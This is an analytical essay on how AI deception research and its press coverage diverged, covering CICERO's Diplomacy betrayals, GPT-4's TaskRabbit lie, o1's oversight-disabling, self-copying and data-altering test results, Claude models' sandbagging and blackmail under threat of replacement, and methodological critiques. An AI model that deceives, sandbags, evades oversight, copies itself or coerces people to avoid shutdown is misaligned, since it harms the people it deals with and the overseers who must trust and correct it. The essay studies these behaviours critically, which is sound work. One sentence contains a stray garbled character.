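If Lewis used "backstab" to mean promising support while already planning to attack, the design did aim to prevent it, though the filter tests show that it could not guarantee this. But Diplomacy players generally call it a stab when someone attacks an ally who trusted them, no matter when the attacker decided to do it. The planner could choose such an attack by comparing expected scores, and that comparison is as close to intention as anything else in CICERO. "Sometimes it changes its mind" therefore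 allows much of what the first half of the statement seems to rule out.

Noam Brown gave a less reassuring account to Popular Science in *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. "Deception exists on a spectrum," he said, and the team was filtering out the most extreme forms because they did not help. Early versions had been more openly deceptive and had played badly. He also said CICERO would sometimes "strategically leave out information", for example about an attack it was planning. By his account, the team removed lies at least partly because lying made CICERO lose games, but left in omissions that helped it.

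Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, told Vice that CICERO performed better when it did not lie, and that it had come to see lying as "a poor strategy", as top human players do. The published method gives little support for the idea that the program learned this itself. The language model never received a reward for winning, so it could not have learned from its results that honesty worked better. The researchers noticed that more honest versions did better, and chose the training labels and filters accordingly.

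Goff also told Vice that CICERO had "learned on its own" not to volunteer information. It may have picked up some of this habit from human messages, but the team had also built the value filter to stop it from revealing its plans.

### One program, opposite headlines

Reporters drew very different conclusions from the same paper. Vice wrote in early 2023 that the designers had deliberately removed the program's ability to lie and made it "totally honest". The Washington Post called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". Wongkamjan and colleagues later quoted the Post's description in their work measuring how CICERO actually played.

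This difference comes partly from whom the reporters interviewed. Vice, which described CICERO as honest, relied on Goff, who thought good players seldom lie. Popular Science relied on Brown, who spoke of a spectrum, and put "deceit" in its headline. The deceit its article describes is mainly omission, which many readers would not expect from a headline about an AI that "can use deceit". But the article explained the omissions clearly, and its account of the design was closer to the paper than Vice's "totally honest".

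*Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* (Pradeep, 2022), published by Screenshot the next day, reused Brown's interview with Popular Science, including his remark about the spectrum. It also introduced an error, reporting that CICERO had come second out of 19 in a "five-game league tournament". The 19 were league participants who had played at least five games, and CICERO won the actual tournament. The Facebook shutdown story also spread through articles that repeated earlier ones, but here the second article kept most of the first one's qualifications.

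The strongest claim that CICERO was honest came from outside Meta. In *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, published in The Conversation, AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote that CICERO was "almost entirely honest" and "always plays straight", while human players often go back on their alliances. He did not seem to want to flatter Meta, since he called the result "a rare piece of good news" from the company and warned that people could misuse the technology.

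Walsh presented his conclusion as based on a close reading of the paper, and suggested that players could exploit CICERO if they knew it would never betray them. The paper does not support that advice. CICERO tried to describe its current plan truthfully, but it could still drop an ally when a better move appeared, so a player who relied on its loyalty might have lost its support.

Science's own news story, which the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies reprinted as *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), reported that "on its own, the agent learned to balance deception and honesty". This repeats the mistake in Goff's statement, although it describes what the program learned less favorably. Self-play taught the planner when changing sides was worthwhile, but it didn't teach CICERO what to tell people, because the practice games contained no messages.

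The same story included the most sceptical comment from the first week. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the university, noted that experts had rated about 10% of CICERO's messages as inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game. "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap," he said. The experts rated unfiltered messages, so the share of inconsistent messages that reached players was probably lower. Gratch was describing poor quality more than dishonesty, but a player who acted on an inconsistent message would still be misled.

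In 2022, some accounts overstated CICERO's honesty and others overstated its deceit. The reassuring accounts came from Meta's own team as well as from outsiders. None of these articles reported how often CICERO had broken its word to the 82 people it played, so readers could not tell whether "honest" or "trickery" was closer to the truth. The question stayed open until other researchers went through the game records and published exchanges that they said showed CICERO lying.

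## How CICERO came to be called a liar, 2023 to 2024

Meta's paper claimed that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful". Aron reports in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?* (Courthouse News) that Peter Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought this sounded "suspiciously rosy". Betraying an ally at the right moment helps a player win at Diplomacy, so Park doubted that a program could reach the top 10% without doing it. Meta had released data from CICERO's games, and Park and his colleagues went through the transcripts.

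*AI Deception*, a survey that defines deception by behaviour, appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* on 10 May 2024. Its case against CICERO consists of four short exchanges.

### Four exchanges from the games

Park and colleagues judged CICERO's promises by whether they were sincere when made and whether they were then kept.

Park and colleagues thought CICERO failed the first standard in a game it played as France, and they called what it did "premeditated deception". CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

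Two exchanges showed CICERO failing the second standard. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to betray it first. CICERO's design did not require it to give its real reasons, so this answer is poor evidence of why it broke the agreement.

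The fourth exchange, which didn't involve promises, followed a ten-minute failure of Meta's computers. When CICERO returned, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues found "numerous examples" of deception that Meta's paper had not reported, but two of these four exchanges had been public since 2022. They credit the exchange about Austria to Belfield and the one about a girlfriend to Dinan, who helped to build CICERO.

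The girlfriend message is the most obvious falsehood of the four and the least informative about strategy. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making the player trust it as a fellow human. Perhaps it did, but imitation of human messages is enough to explain the excuse, and CICERO's opponents already thought it was a person.

### Was the North Sea promise a plot?

Meta had already admitted in December 2022 that CICERO broke its word. CICERO's developers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that it did not always do what it had discussed, because it might change its mind. They denied only that it lied intentionally to mislead opponents. The two betrayals are consistent with a change of mind, so Park and colleagues needed the North Sea exchange to refute the denial.

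They relied on the order of the messages. CICERO made its promise to England only after it had planned the attack with Germany, so in their view it could not have made the promise sincerely and changed its mind later, which would have been the most innocent explanation.

But it does not rule out that CICERO changed its plan more than once. CICERO kept recalculating its plan, so it could have planned to attack while talking to Germany, to support England while talking to England, and then to attack again. Each message would have matched the plan at that moment. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong from 2025 or later, accepts that this is technically possible. It also describes CICERO's first message to Germany as a question about which of them should advance. If so, the original plan was less settled than Park and colleagues imply.

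CICERO may instead have planned to attack throughout, and its filter may have failed to stop a message that contradicted the plan, as it sometimes did in Meta's test. Or the check may not have covered the promise at all. CICERO's intent was a list of moves, and a conditional promise to help if somebody invades may not have matched any move on the list.

None of these explanations requires CICERO to have planned a deception. A human conspirator might promise to defend England so that England leaves the sea open, then take it with Germany. CICERO had no component that planned a series of messages in this way. A separate filter rejected messages that would hurt CICERO's own plans, which could hide an attack, but forming a false alliance in order to attack later would have taken more foresight than the published design provides.

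The best evidence on the other side is a message CICERO sent to Germany, quoted in the LessWrong essay: "England thinks I'm supporting him". CICERO was describing the false belief that its promise had created, and was arranging to benefit from it. A language model trained on thousands of human conspiracies might well write such a sentence by imitation. But a person who sent it would have trouble convincing anyone that they had innocently changed their plans.

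The essay calls the repeated-change explanation "absurd" as a way of thinking about deception, and argues that what matters is whether CICERO's words and actions together look deceptive and harm another player. That is a good argument for defining deception by behaviour, but it does not support "premeditated", which describes how CICERO reached its decision. To settle that, researchers would need the plan CICERO held when it sent each message, and Park and colleagues reported only the messages.

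### What "expert liar" adds

The transcripts show that CICERO told people things that turned out to be false, that it attacked players it had promised peace, and that at least one false promise suited its plans. This is enough to refute Toby Walsh's 2022 claim that it "always plays straight".

The four exchanges do not establish how often CICERO lied. Meta AI reported that it sent an average of 130 messages a game over 40 games, or about 5,200 in all. Four exchanges chosen from so many could come from a program that lied constantly or from one that lied less than any other player. Frequency matters because Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires a regular pattern. They wrote that CICERO "systematically" betrayed its allies, but gave no count.

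In the preprint, Park and colleagues also called CICERO "an expert liar". The word "liar" normally implies an intention to mislead, which their definition of deception had deliberately left out. To show that CICERO was unusually skilled, as "expert" implies, they would have had to compare it with other players, or at least find out how often people believed it.

They came closest to evidence of skill at deception when they wrote that repeated deception had helped CICERO to an "overwhelming" victory in the North Sea game, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But CICERO was playing France in that game. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, some with messages and some without, and found that playing France was worth 2.8 more supply centres than playing Russia, the median power. The most useful form of communication added only 0.2, with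 an uncertainty range that included zero. No humans played in those games, so deception may still have helped against people, but the results show that CICERO could win easily as France for other reasons.

### The headlines of May 2024

Park and his co-author Simon Goldstein had told the story to general readers in September 2023, in The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*. The preprint had called CICERO an "expert liar", and the article called it "a master of deception". They quoted the developer Mike Lewis's statement that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", but left out his next remark, that it sometimes changes its mind, which the preprint had at least argued against. Without that remark, any broken alliance seems to prove Meta wrong.

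The press release for the Patterns article repeated "master of deception" eight months later, and this time the phrase spread widely. Park's general explanation in the release was that AI systems deceive because deception turned out to be the best way to do well at their training task. That explanation fits Pluribus's bluffs but not CICERO, whose more openly deceptive early versions had played badly.

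The news agency AFP sent the story around the world. *AI systems are already deceiving us* (Ahmed, 2024) began with the old warnings about AI "going rogue" and reported that, according to the new paper, this was already happening. It retold the North Sea exchange accurately and again quoted only the first half of Lewis's statement.

AFP also obtained a reply from Meta, which said that CICERO was "purely a research project", that the models could only play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. Meta did not dispute that CICERO had deceived people. Its answer was reasonable for readers who feared that it would release a lying chatbot, but did not address whether the 2022 paper's description of CICERO as largely honest was right. As AFP reported it, the reply also left out the defence that Meta's developers had given on Reddit.

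Not every article told readers that lying is normal in Diplomacy. AFP described it as a game "where building alliances is key" and never mentioned that players routinely break those alliances. Aron quoted Park himself as saying that backstabbing is "a very important part" of it. Both articles dated Meta's paper to 2022, so readers could work out that the main example was about 18 months old. But few would have done so, and AFP introduced its examples as the conduct of "current AI systems".

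The headlines gave less help, and several turned a finding about one game-playing program into a finding about AI:

- Live Science's *'Master of deception'* used Park's phrase about CICERO to introduce the claim that "current AI models" can expertly manipulate people.
- Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, from a press service for science journalists, announced that AI had "mastered the art of deception".
- BroBible's *Scary New Study Warns AI Systems Are Teaching Themselves To Deceive* made the learning sound like the machines' own project.
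- New York Post's *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans* did name CICERO, but used the present tense for a program that had finished its training before it played people in 2022.

None of these headlines mentioned a game. Park and colleagues had reviewed other people's experiments and read CICERO's transcripts, but ProPakistani's *Meta's AI and ChatGPT Are Capable of Tricking Us* (2024) reported that MIT researchers had "tested" some of the most popular language models.

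The most careful headline writing was in MIT Technology Review. *AI systems are getting better at tricking us* (Williams, 2024) put "deceived" in quotation marks, and the line under the headline described the behaviour as AI "mindlessly achieving the goals we've set for it". That description overcorrects a little for CICERO, because its designers had given it the goal of being honest as well as winning.

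Journalists could also draw on Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, a collection of comments from five academics. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that backstabbing is as common in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker, and that human players know they may be deceived. He said people who play against an AI should also know that it can deceive them. CICERO's opponents in 2022 knew the game involved deception but had not been warned that an AI could deceive them.

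Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds defended the survey. He thought Park and colleagues had tried to avoid treating machines as people and had made a convincing case under their definition. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London did not find the definition persuasive, but thought it strange that CICERO's designers had not expected deceit in a game that rewards it. He asked who was more deceptive, the program or the company that "tried to persuade us that such system wouldn't lie to win". His question applies more to Meta's publicity than to its paper on CICERO, which acknowledged that the program sometimes contradicted its plans.

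### Counting the broken promises

A month after the headlines, Wongkamjan and colleagues published the first measurements of how often CICERO misled people. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. Humans filled 69 seats in total and played for more than 200 hours. The players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike the players of 2022, they knew from the start that some of their opponents were programs.

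CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, though its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance.

The first of the researchers' three measures was broken commitments, an idea they took from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). A program translated each message into a formal description of the moves it mentioned and compared those moves with the sender's final orders.

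In the study, the human players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. CICERO could not mark its own messages, so the study contains no count of CICERO's lies.

The third was persuasion. Players entered their planned moves before talks began, and the researchers logged CICERO's plans. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

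| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% | 5.3% | Not recorded | 8.6% |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 0.8% | Not recorded | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 0.6% | Not recorded | Not recorded | 7.0% |

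Wongkamjan and colleagues give lower rates than the table for the lies people admitted, 0.6% to other humans and 3.7% to CICERO, because they divided both counts by all the messages humans sent. The table divides each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient. By either measure, people lied more to CICERO, and the researchers think this was because people believed it would not hold a grudge.

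Per message, CICERO broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. It was also about half as good as human players at persuading people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and wins because it knows which moves to make. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the description of CICERO as a "master of deception".

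The comparison has weaknesses, though. A rate of 0.8% does not mean that CICERO kept more than 99% of its promises, because many messages contain no promise. CICERO also sent more messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a human. Per player, CICERO and humans broke nearly the same number of commitments, about 1.3 and 1.4 a game.

The detector was unreliable too. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 lies. The detector caught 20 of these, but it also flagged 19 messages the experts considered honest, so about half of its alarms were false. If false alarms were equally common for people and CICERO, removing them would widen the gap in CICERO's favour. But the detector may have misread the two at different rates, and the researchers did not report its accuracy separately for each.

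The detector probably missed more deception by humans than by CICERO, because people often lied about relationships and it could only detect lies about moves. In one game, the human playing Italy falsely told CICERO, which was playing Turkey, that Italy was open to an alliance. The detector could not catch this lie because the player had not named a specific move.

Human players suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments per message than they did. They were bad judges of lies in general. Of the 162 messages from other humans that they suspected, the senders had marked only five as false. In a survey after the games, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had. Knowing that a program was present may have made people suspicious, and CICERO's habit of contradicting itself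 probably added to their suspicion.

Players also got better at spotting CICERO during a game. The researchers scored their guesses from 0 to 1, using a measure that rewards both finding the programs and not accusing people. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and first-time opponents reached 0.77. The rise suggests that players learned something from CICERO's behaviour. The final score is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because CICERO held about four of the other six seats in a typical game. If the score was for identifying CICERO rather than people, a player who labelled everybody a program would have scored nearly 0.8.

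Some accounts of the study overstated its findings in CICERO's favour. USC Viterbi reported that humans "lead the way in lying" and were more intentionally deceptive than CICERO, but the study had counted intentional lies only for humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues could have roughly counted CICERO's lies by comparing its messages with its plans when it sent them, but they used the plans they logged to measure persuasion.

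### How CICERO could deceive, and deceive less than people

Park and colleagues asked whether CICERO deceived at all, because Meta had described it as largely honest, while Wongkamjan and colleagues asked whether it deceived more or less than the people it played. Their answers do not conflict. If CICERO broke commitments in 2022 at the rate the detector found in 2024, the detector would have raised about 40 alarms over CICERO's 5,200 messages, perhaps half of them genuine. A reader of the transcripts would have found plenty of betrayals to publish, even though the average human player would have committed more per message.

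Human players also changed their minds. In one of the 2024 games, Germany asked France, played by a human, to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed and marked the answer as truthful, then moved into Burgundy. Under Park and colleagues' second standard, France failed to make an honest commitment, though most Diplomacy players would probably consider the move ordinary.

Later writers have disagreed more about how much CICERO's behavior matters than about what it did. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) grades research on deception by the harm its methods could do if misused. It gives the CICERO research 2 out of 4 on all five of its measures, for an overall rating of moderate risk, the level for deception that could cause recoverable harm in a limited setting. The rating does not measure how often CICERO deceived anyone.

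*We need to talk about Cicero* criticises both sides. It accuses Meta of hiding deception behind the phrase "changes its mind" and suggests that the developers knew better. That suggestion is speculative, and the essay acknowledges that Meta released the transcripts that exposed the problem. The essay also argues that CICERO's success is evidence that occasional deception helps. This does not follow, because CICERO did about as well in the later experiments when it could barely communicate.

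Its criticism of Park and colleagues is stronger. They required a player to keep every promise, which would make it dishonest to back out even after giving fair warning. The essay compares two people who each agree to share a flat and are then offered a job in another town. One says so at once, and the other says nothing for weeks. Both break the agreement, but the second also leaves the other person relying on it. By that standard, CICERO was at fault for letting England go on expecting help after CICERO's plan had changed. Its designers had given it no reason to send a warning.

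## Reports of scheming models since 2023

Meta presented CICERO as largely honest, and outsiders searched its games for betrayals. In the scheming stories that followed, developers and the testers they worked with published the alarming results themselves, usually in a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. The four questions asked about the Facebook and CICERO stories apply here too, but describing what the system did takes more care because the testers designed the situations to bring out bad behaviour. Any account of a model's actions has to include what the testers set up.

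In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. Vice's headline, *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*, got the order wrong, since the lie came after the hiring. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the test, has released a transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*. It shows that the prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account and a fake name. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand and, when it got stuck, wrote one line of reasoning for it, pointing out that the worker could solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. But GPT-4 made up the lie itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal this and needed an excuse, then claimed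 to have a vision impairment. Futurism misreported this reasoning as part of the prompt and called the episode an example of an algorithm "being able to escape human control". But the worker's last answer came too late to use, and Vice reported that the testers had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself. Summerfield and colleagues rightly stressed how much help the model had, but they also wrote that no transcript was public and that the researcher might have encouraged the lie. The transcript contains no such encouragement, although it leaves out the exact wording of the prompts.

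### How o1 "tried to escape"

OpenAI published the *o1 System Card* on 5 December 2024 with the release of o1, an early reasoning model. The card included tests by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deception in AI systems. Apollo gave o1 a goal and, in most of the tests, told it to pursue that goal above everything else. While working on a task, o1 came across clear evidence that its developers or users wanted something different. It could then adopt their goal or pursue its original goal, openly or covertly. Apollo counted only covert pursuit as scheming.

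Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* quotes one of the prompts, which gave the model the goal of maximising protected areas for endangered species and included the line "Nothing else matters." The model then read a document in which the user planned to profit from extracting resources in those areas, and to shut down and retrain the model if it got in the way.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the strong instruction |
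|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Covertly altered data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

When Apollo questioned o1 about its actions, o1 denied doing anything or made up an explanation in 99% of cases. TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception*, however, reported that o1 confessed about 20% of the time. The two sources may have counted follow-up questions differently, but neither explains the difference.

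OpenAI wrote in o1's system card that the scenarios were not necessarily representative of normal use. Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it was not good enough at acting on its own, though the tests did not directly measure that risk. Apollo also had no access to o1's full reasoning and had to prompt it for short summaries. No model could have escaped. TIME explained that the copied files did not contain the models themselves, which Apollo's researchers did not have.

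TIME gave the best account of the tests for general readers. It reported that Apollo ran them hundreds of times per model, that the models deceived in a minority of runs, and that some did so about 1% of the time without the strong instruction. It also described a test that drew less attention but showed a larger effect, in which models answered simple maths questions after reading that their developers would remove their mathematical abilities if they scored above 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had reason to do well and 34% when it had reason to do badly. It underperformed even when Apollo gave it no goal that depended on keeping those abilities.

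Most headlines were about escape. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape* presented as certain something o1 did in 2% of runs. BGR, which had also published the 2017 article about panicking Facebook engineers, wrote in *ChatGPT o1 tried to escape and save itself* (2024) that the model acted "out of fear". Futurism reported the 5% and 2% figures but wrote that o1 "pursued survival at all costs", although Apollo had told it to pursue its assigned goal at all costs. The Express Tribune's *New chatgpt model o1 caught lying, avoiding shutdown in safety tests* (2024) reported that instruction, but under a line about the model's "apparent self-awareness". Bowkett's Daily Mail article, *‘Scheming’ ChatGPT AI bot tried to stop itself being shut down*, said OpenAI had "admitted" the behaviour, though the company had published it without being asked.

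These headlines focused on the rarest behaviour in the table, and the only one that disappeared without the strong instruction. Covert changes to data were about ten times as common as attempts at copying, and o1 still made them in 6% of runs without that instruction. They also fit the definition of scheming well, because o1 appeared to complete the task as requested. TechCrunch's headline, *OpenAI's o1 model sure tries to deceive humans a lot* (reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation), was closer to the results, but "a lot" overstated behaviour that occurred in fewer than one in five runs, in tests designed to produce it.

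Transformer, a newsletter about AI, initially reported the 5% and 2% without mentioning the strong instruction. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, corrected this within a day, on 6 December, adding the prompts and the lower rates and apologising. He still thought the result mattered, because companies are likely to give models similar instructions without meaning any harm. RBC-Ukraine's *Unpredictable AI* reported under its headline that ChatGPT "escapes control" and embedded Hashim's original post on X, which had none of the added context.

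The story resurfaced on 29 June 2025, when Urbain (2025) wrote in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, a report for the news agency AFP, that o1 had tried to download itself onto external servers "and denied it when caught red-handed". A post on X on 7 July, which NewsX reproduced, made the same claim in similar words, so it may have drawn on AFP. LADbible also ran the story. Neither AFP's sentence nor the post mentioned that the tests were seven months old or that o1 had done this in 2% of runs.

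That same month Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in London that a chatbot had "actually copied itself onto the other server". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objected, "A human told it to care". The prompts that Transformer quotes did tell the model to pursue a goal, but they did not tell it to evade oversight or copy itself.

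BGR's "fear" and Futurism's "survival" describe o1 as if it had feelings, but this wording may alarm readers less than critics suppose. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Some read explanations with humanlike wording, such as "how they think", and others read the same explanations without it. The wording had little or no effect on their views about losing control of AI, replacing workers or safety testing. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially. Participants read several pages in one sitting, rather than seeing alarming headlines for years, but the result suggests that the claim that o1 "tried to escape" worried people more than the悦 words "out of fear" did.

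### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. The prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

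Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

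Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84% because that rate comes from one scenario that Anthropic built to produce blackmail, while "rare" describes the whole assessment. A reader who sees only the percentage could easily think that Claude blackmails people most of the time.

The blackmail is a poor example of scheming, because scheming has to be covert and Claude made its threats openly. Anthropic reported that the model nearly always described such actions without trying to hide them. Threatening to reveal a real affair is coercion rather than deception in either sense, because it gives the engineer no false belief. Coercion may be just as serious, but it does not show that the model was pretending to comply. Anthropic found no significant signs of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals.

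The card did contain evidence of deception. Apollo tested an early version of the model, found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributed the deception largely, but not entirely, to the early version's strong tendency to obey harmful instructions in its prompt. The company reported that further training had largely removed the model's willingness to help with harmful requests.

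The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% from the released model and then Apollo's verdict on the early version. Both quotations were accurate, but readers would have assumed they described the same model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also put deception and blackmail together in its headline, but the article said the emails were fictional. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that Anthropic had denied the model ethical options.

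A month later AFP left out most of this context. Urbain wrote near the top of his report that Claude had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer" under threat of being unplugged. The model's outputs were real, but Anthropic had invented the company, the engineer and the affair. Urbain did not say that the engineer was fictional, and he gave no rates. Several paragraphs down, he reported that such behaviour emerged only when researchers stress-tested models with extreme scenarios. He also quoted Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, who said, "We're not making anything up," and Simon Goldstein, a co-author of Park's 2023 survey of AI deception.

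### From one model to "all AI models"

In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up on 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The scenario had changed since the system card, where Claude's rate was 84%, and the person having the affair was now a company executive, so the higher rate does not mean that Claude had become worse.

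Nolan described 79% as the lowest rate, but some models scored far lower in adapted versions of the test. iAfrica reported that OpenAI's o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs, its o4-mini in 1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 12%. Anthropic had left the two OpenAI models out of its main results because they misunderstood the prompt or invented details. The adapted tests are therefore not directly comparable with the main ones, but they are evidence against the idea that every model behaves the same way.

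*When AI Goes Rogue* (Harvey, 2025), an eWeek article, had the alternative headline "Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be". Two of the 16 models had each chosen blackmail in 96% of runs, but Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, misread this rate and reported that 96% of top AI models had chosen blackmail. That share is impossible with 16 models, since 15 of them would be about 94%.

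Anthropic also tested whether models would cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. It called this set-up "extremely contrived", but most of the models took actions that led to his fictional death. Salib (2025) made this the headline of a commentary first published in Lawfare, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The line below the headline explained that the results came from simulations.

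Nolan quoted Anthropic's strong caveat that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real uses would usually offer better alternatives. But Anthropic itself encouraged the more dramatic reading here by writing that the models "didn't stumble into misaligned behavior accidentally; they calculated it as the optimal path". The models' choice is not surprising if the researchers had removed every other path to the goal.

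### How these reports differ from the earlier ones

In 2017 Facebook called its bots' garbled English a language of their own, and in 2022 Meta's team overstated CICERO's honesty, but the system cards for o1 and Claude Opus 4 were more careful than most of the coverage. They included the alarming results, how often they occurred and the limits of the tests, so a reporter could have checked them without interviewing anybody. This probably helped Hashim to correct his article in a day. In 2017 reporters had needed Lewis and Batra to explain which experiments Facebook had stopped and why. With o1 and Claude Opus 4 there was also less doubt about who had produced the words, the main problem with Moltbook.

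The purpose of the experiments had also changed. The drift in Facebook's bots was an accident, and the rate at which CICERO broke commitments describes how it behaved in the game it was built to play. The 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 comes from a test in which Anthropic had closed off the alternatives, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would blackmail anyone at a real company. It is also easier to misread than CICERO's rate, because it looks like a measure of how often Claude blackmails people in general.

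### The ape-language comparison

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee named Washoe and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough.

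Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, studied a chimpanzee named Nim, hoping to confirm that apes could learn language. He recorded Nim's interactions with his trainers and counted the signs instead of collecting the best examples. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. His longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Nim may only have learned that he would eventually get what he wanted if he kept signing. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

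Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in work on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. They also note that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of researchers, most of whom were already worried about advanced AI.

In their most useful example, a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert, then shows it information that another is better, and the model sometimes recommends the other. Nobody would find this alarming. Many scheming tests also give a model two conflicting goals, but they involve shutdown or sabotage instead of dessert. Researchers could run both versions and compare how often the model switches goals. If it switches just as often in both, the behavior is not specific to shutdown or sabotage.

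Summerfield and colleagues also criticise a paper that inferred that models "know" when someone is testing them from their ability to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary conversations. This ability does not show that a model knows when it is being tested, just as sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors.

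### The best replies

The complaint about anecdotes applies to the TaskRabbit story but less well to the o1 tests. Apollo ran those hundreds of times, reported rates, tested several models and compared o1 with and without the strong instruction. The maths test also had a proper comparison, because the models had a reason to fail in only one condition. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that most of the papers report descriptive statistics, and they praise one Anthropic experiment for its control condition. Their point about dessert still holds, because removing the strong instruction does not show whether the subject of the conflict matters.

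Defenders of anecdotes argue that one example is enough to show that something can happen, and that worst cases matter most in safety. Summerfield and colleagues agree that examples can reveal possible risks, but argue that if a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, one bad call might be a mistake, and only a pattern would show cheating. They are right that showing a tendency takes a pattern, but a single example can be reason enough to investigate.

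Another reply is that harm does not depend on what goes on inside the model. Apollo's researchers, quoted in Transformer, argued that models only "roleplaying as evil AIs" could still cause real damage. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor who plays a gangster goes home afterwards. An AI agent with access to a company's email, however, can send a threat whether or not it is playing a part. This is a persuasive argument that a particular action can be dangerous, but the model might not take the same action without a prompt that suggests the role.

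Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes is also limited because AI models improve every few months, whereas chimpanzees' language skills did not. A weak sign of scheming in 2024 could therefore be an early sign of something larger, unlike a weak sign of grammar in Washoe. They accept that researchers may sometimes need to publish quickly for this reason, but think the field favours speed over rigour too much.

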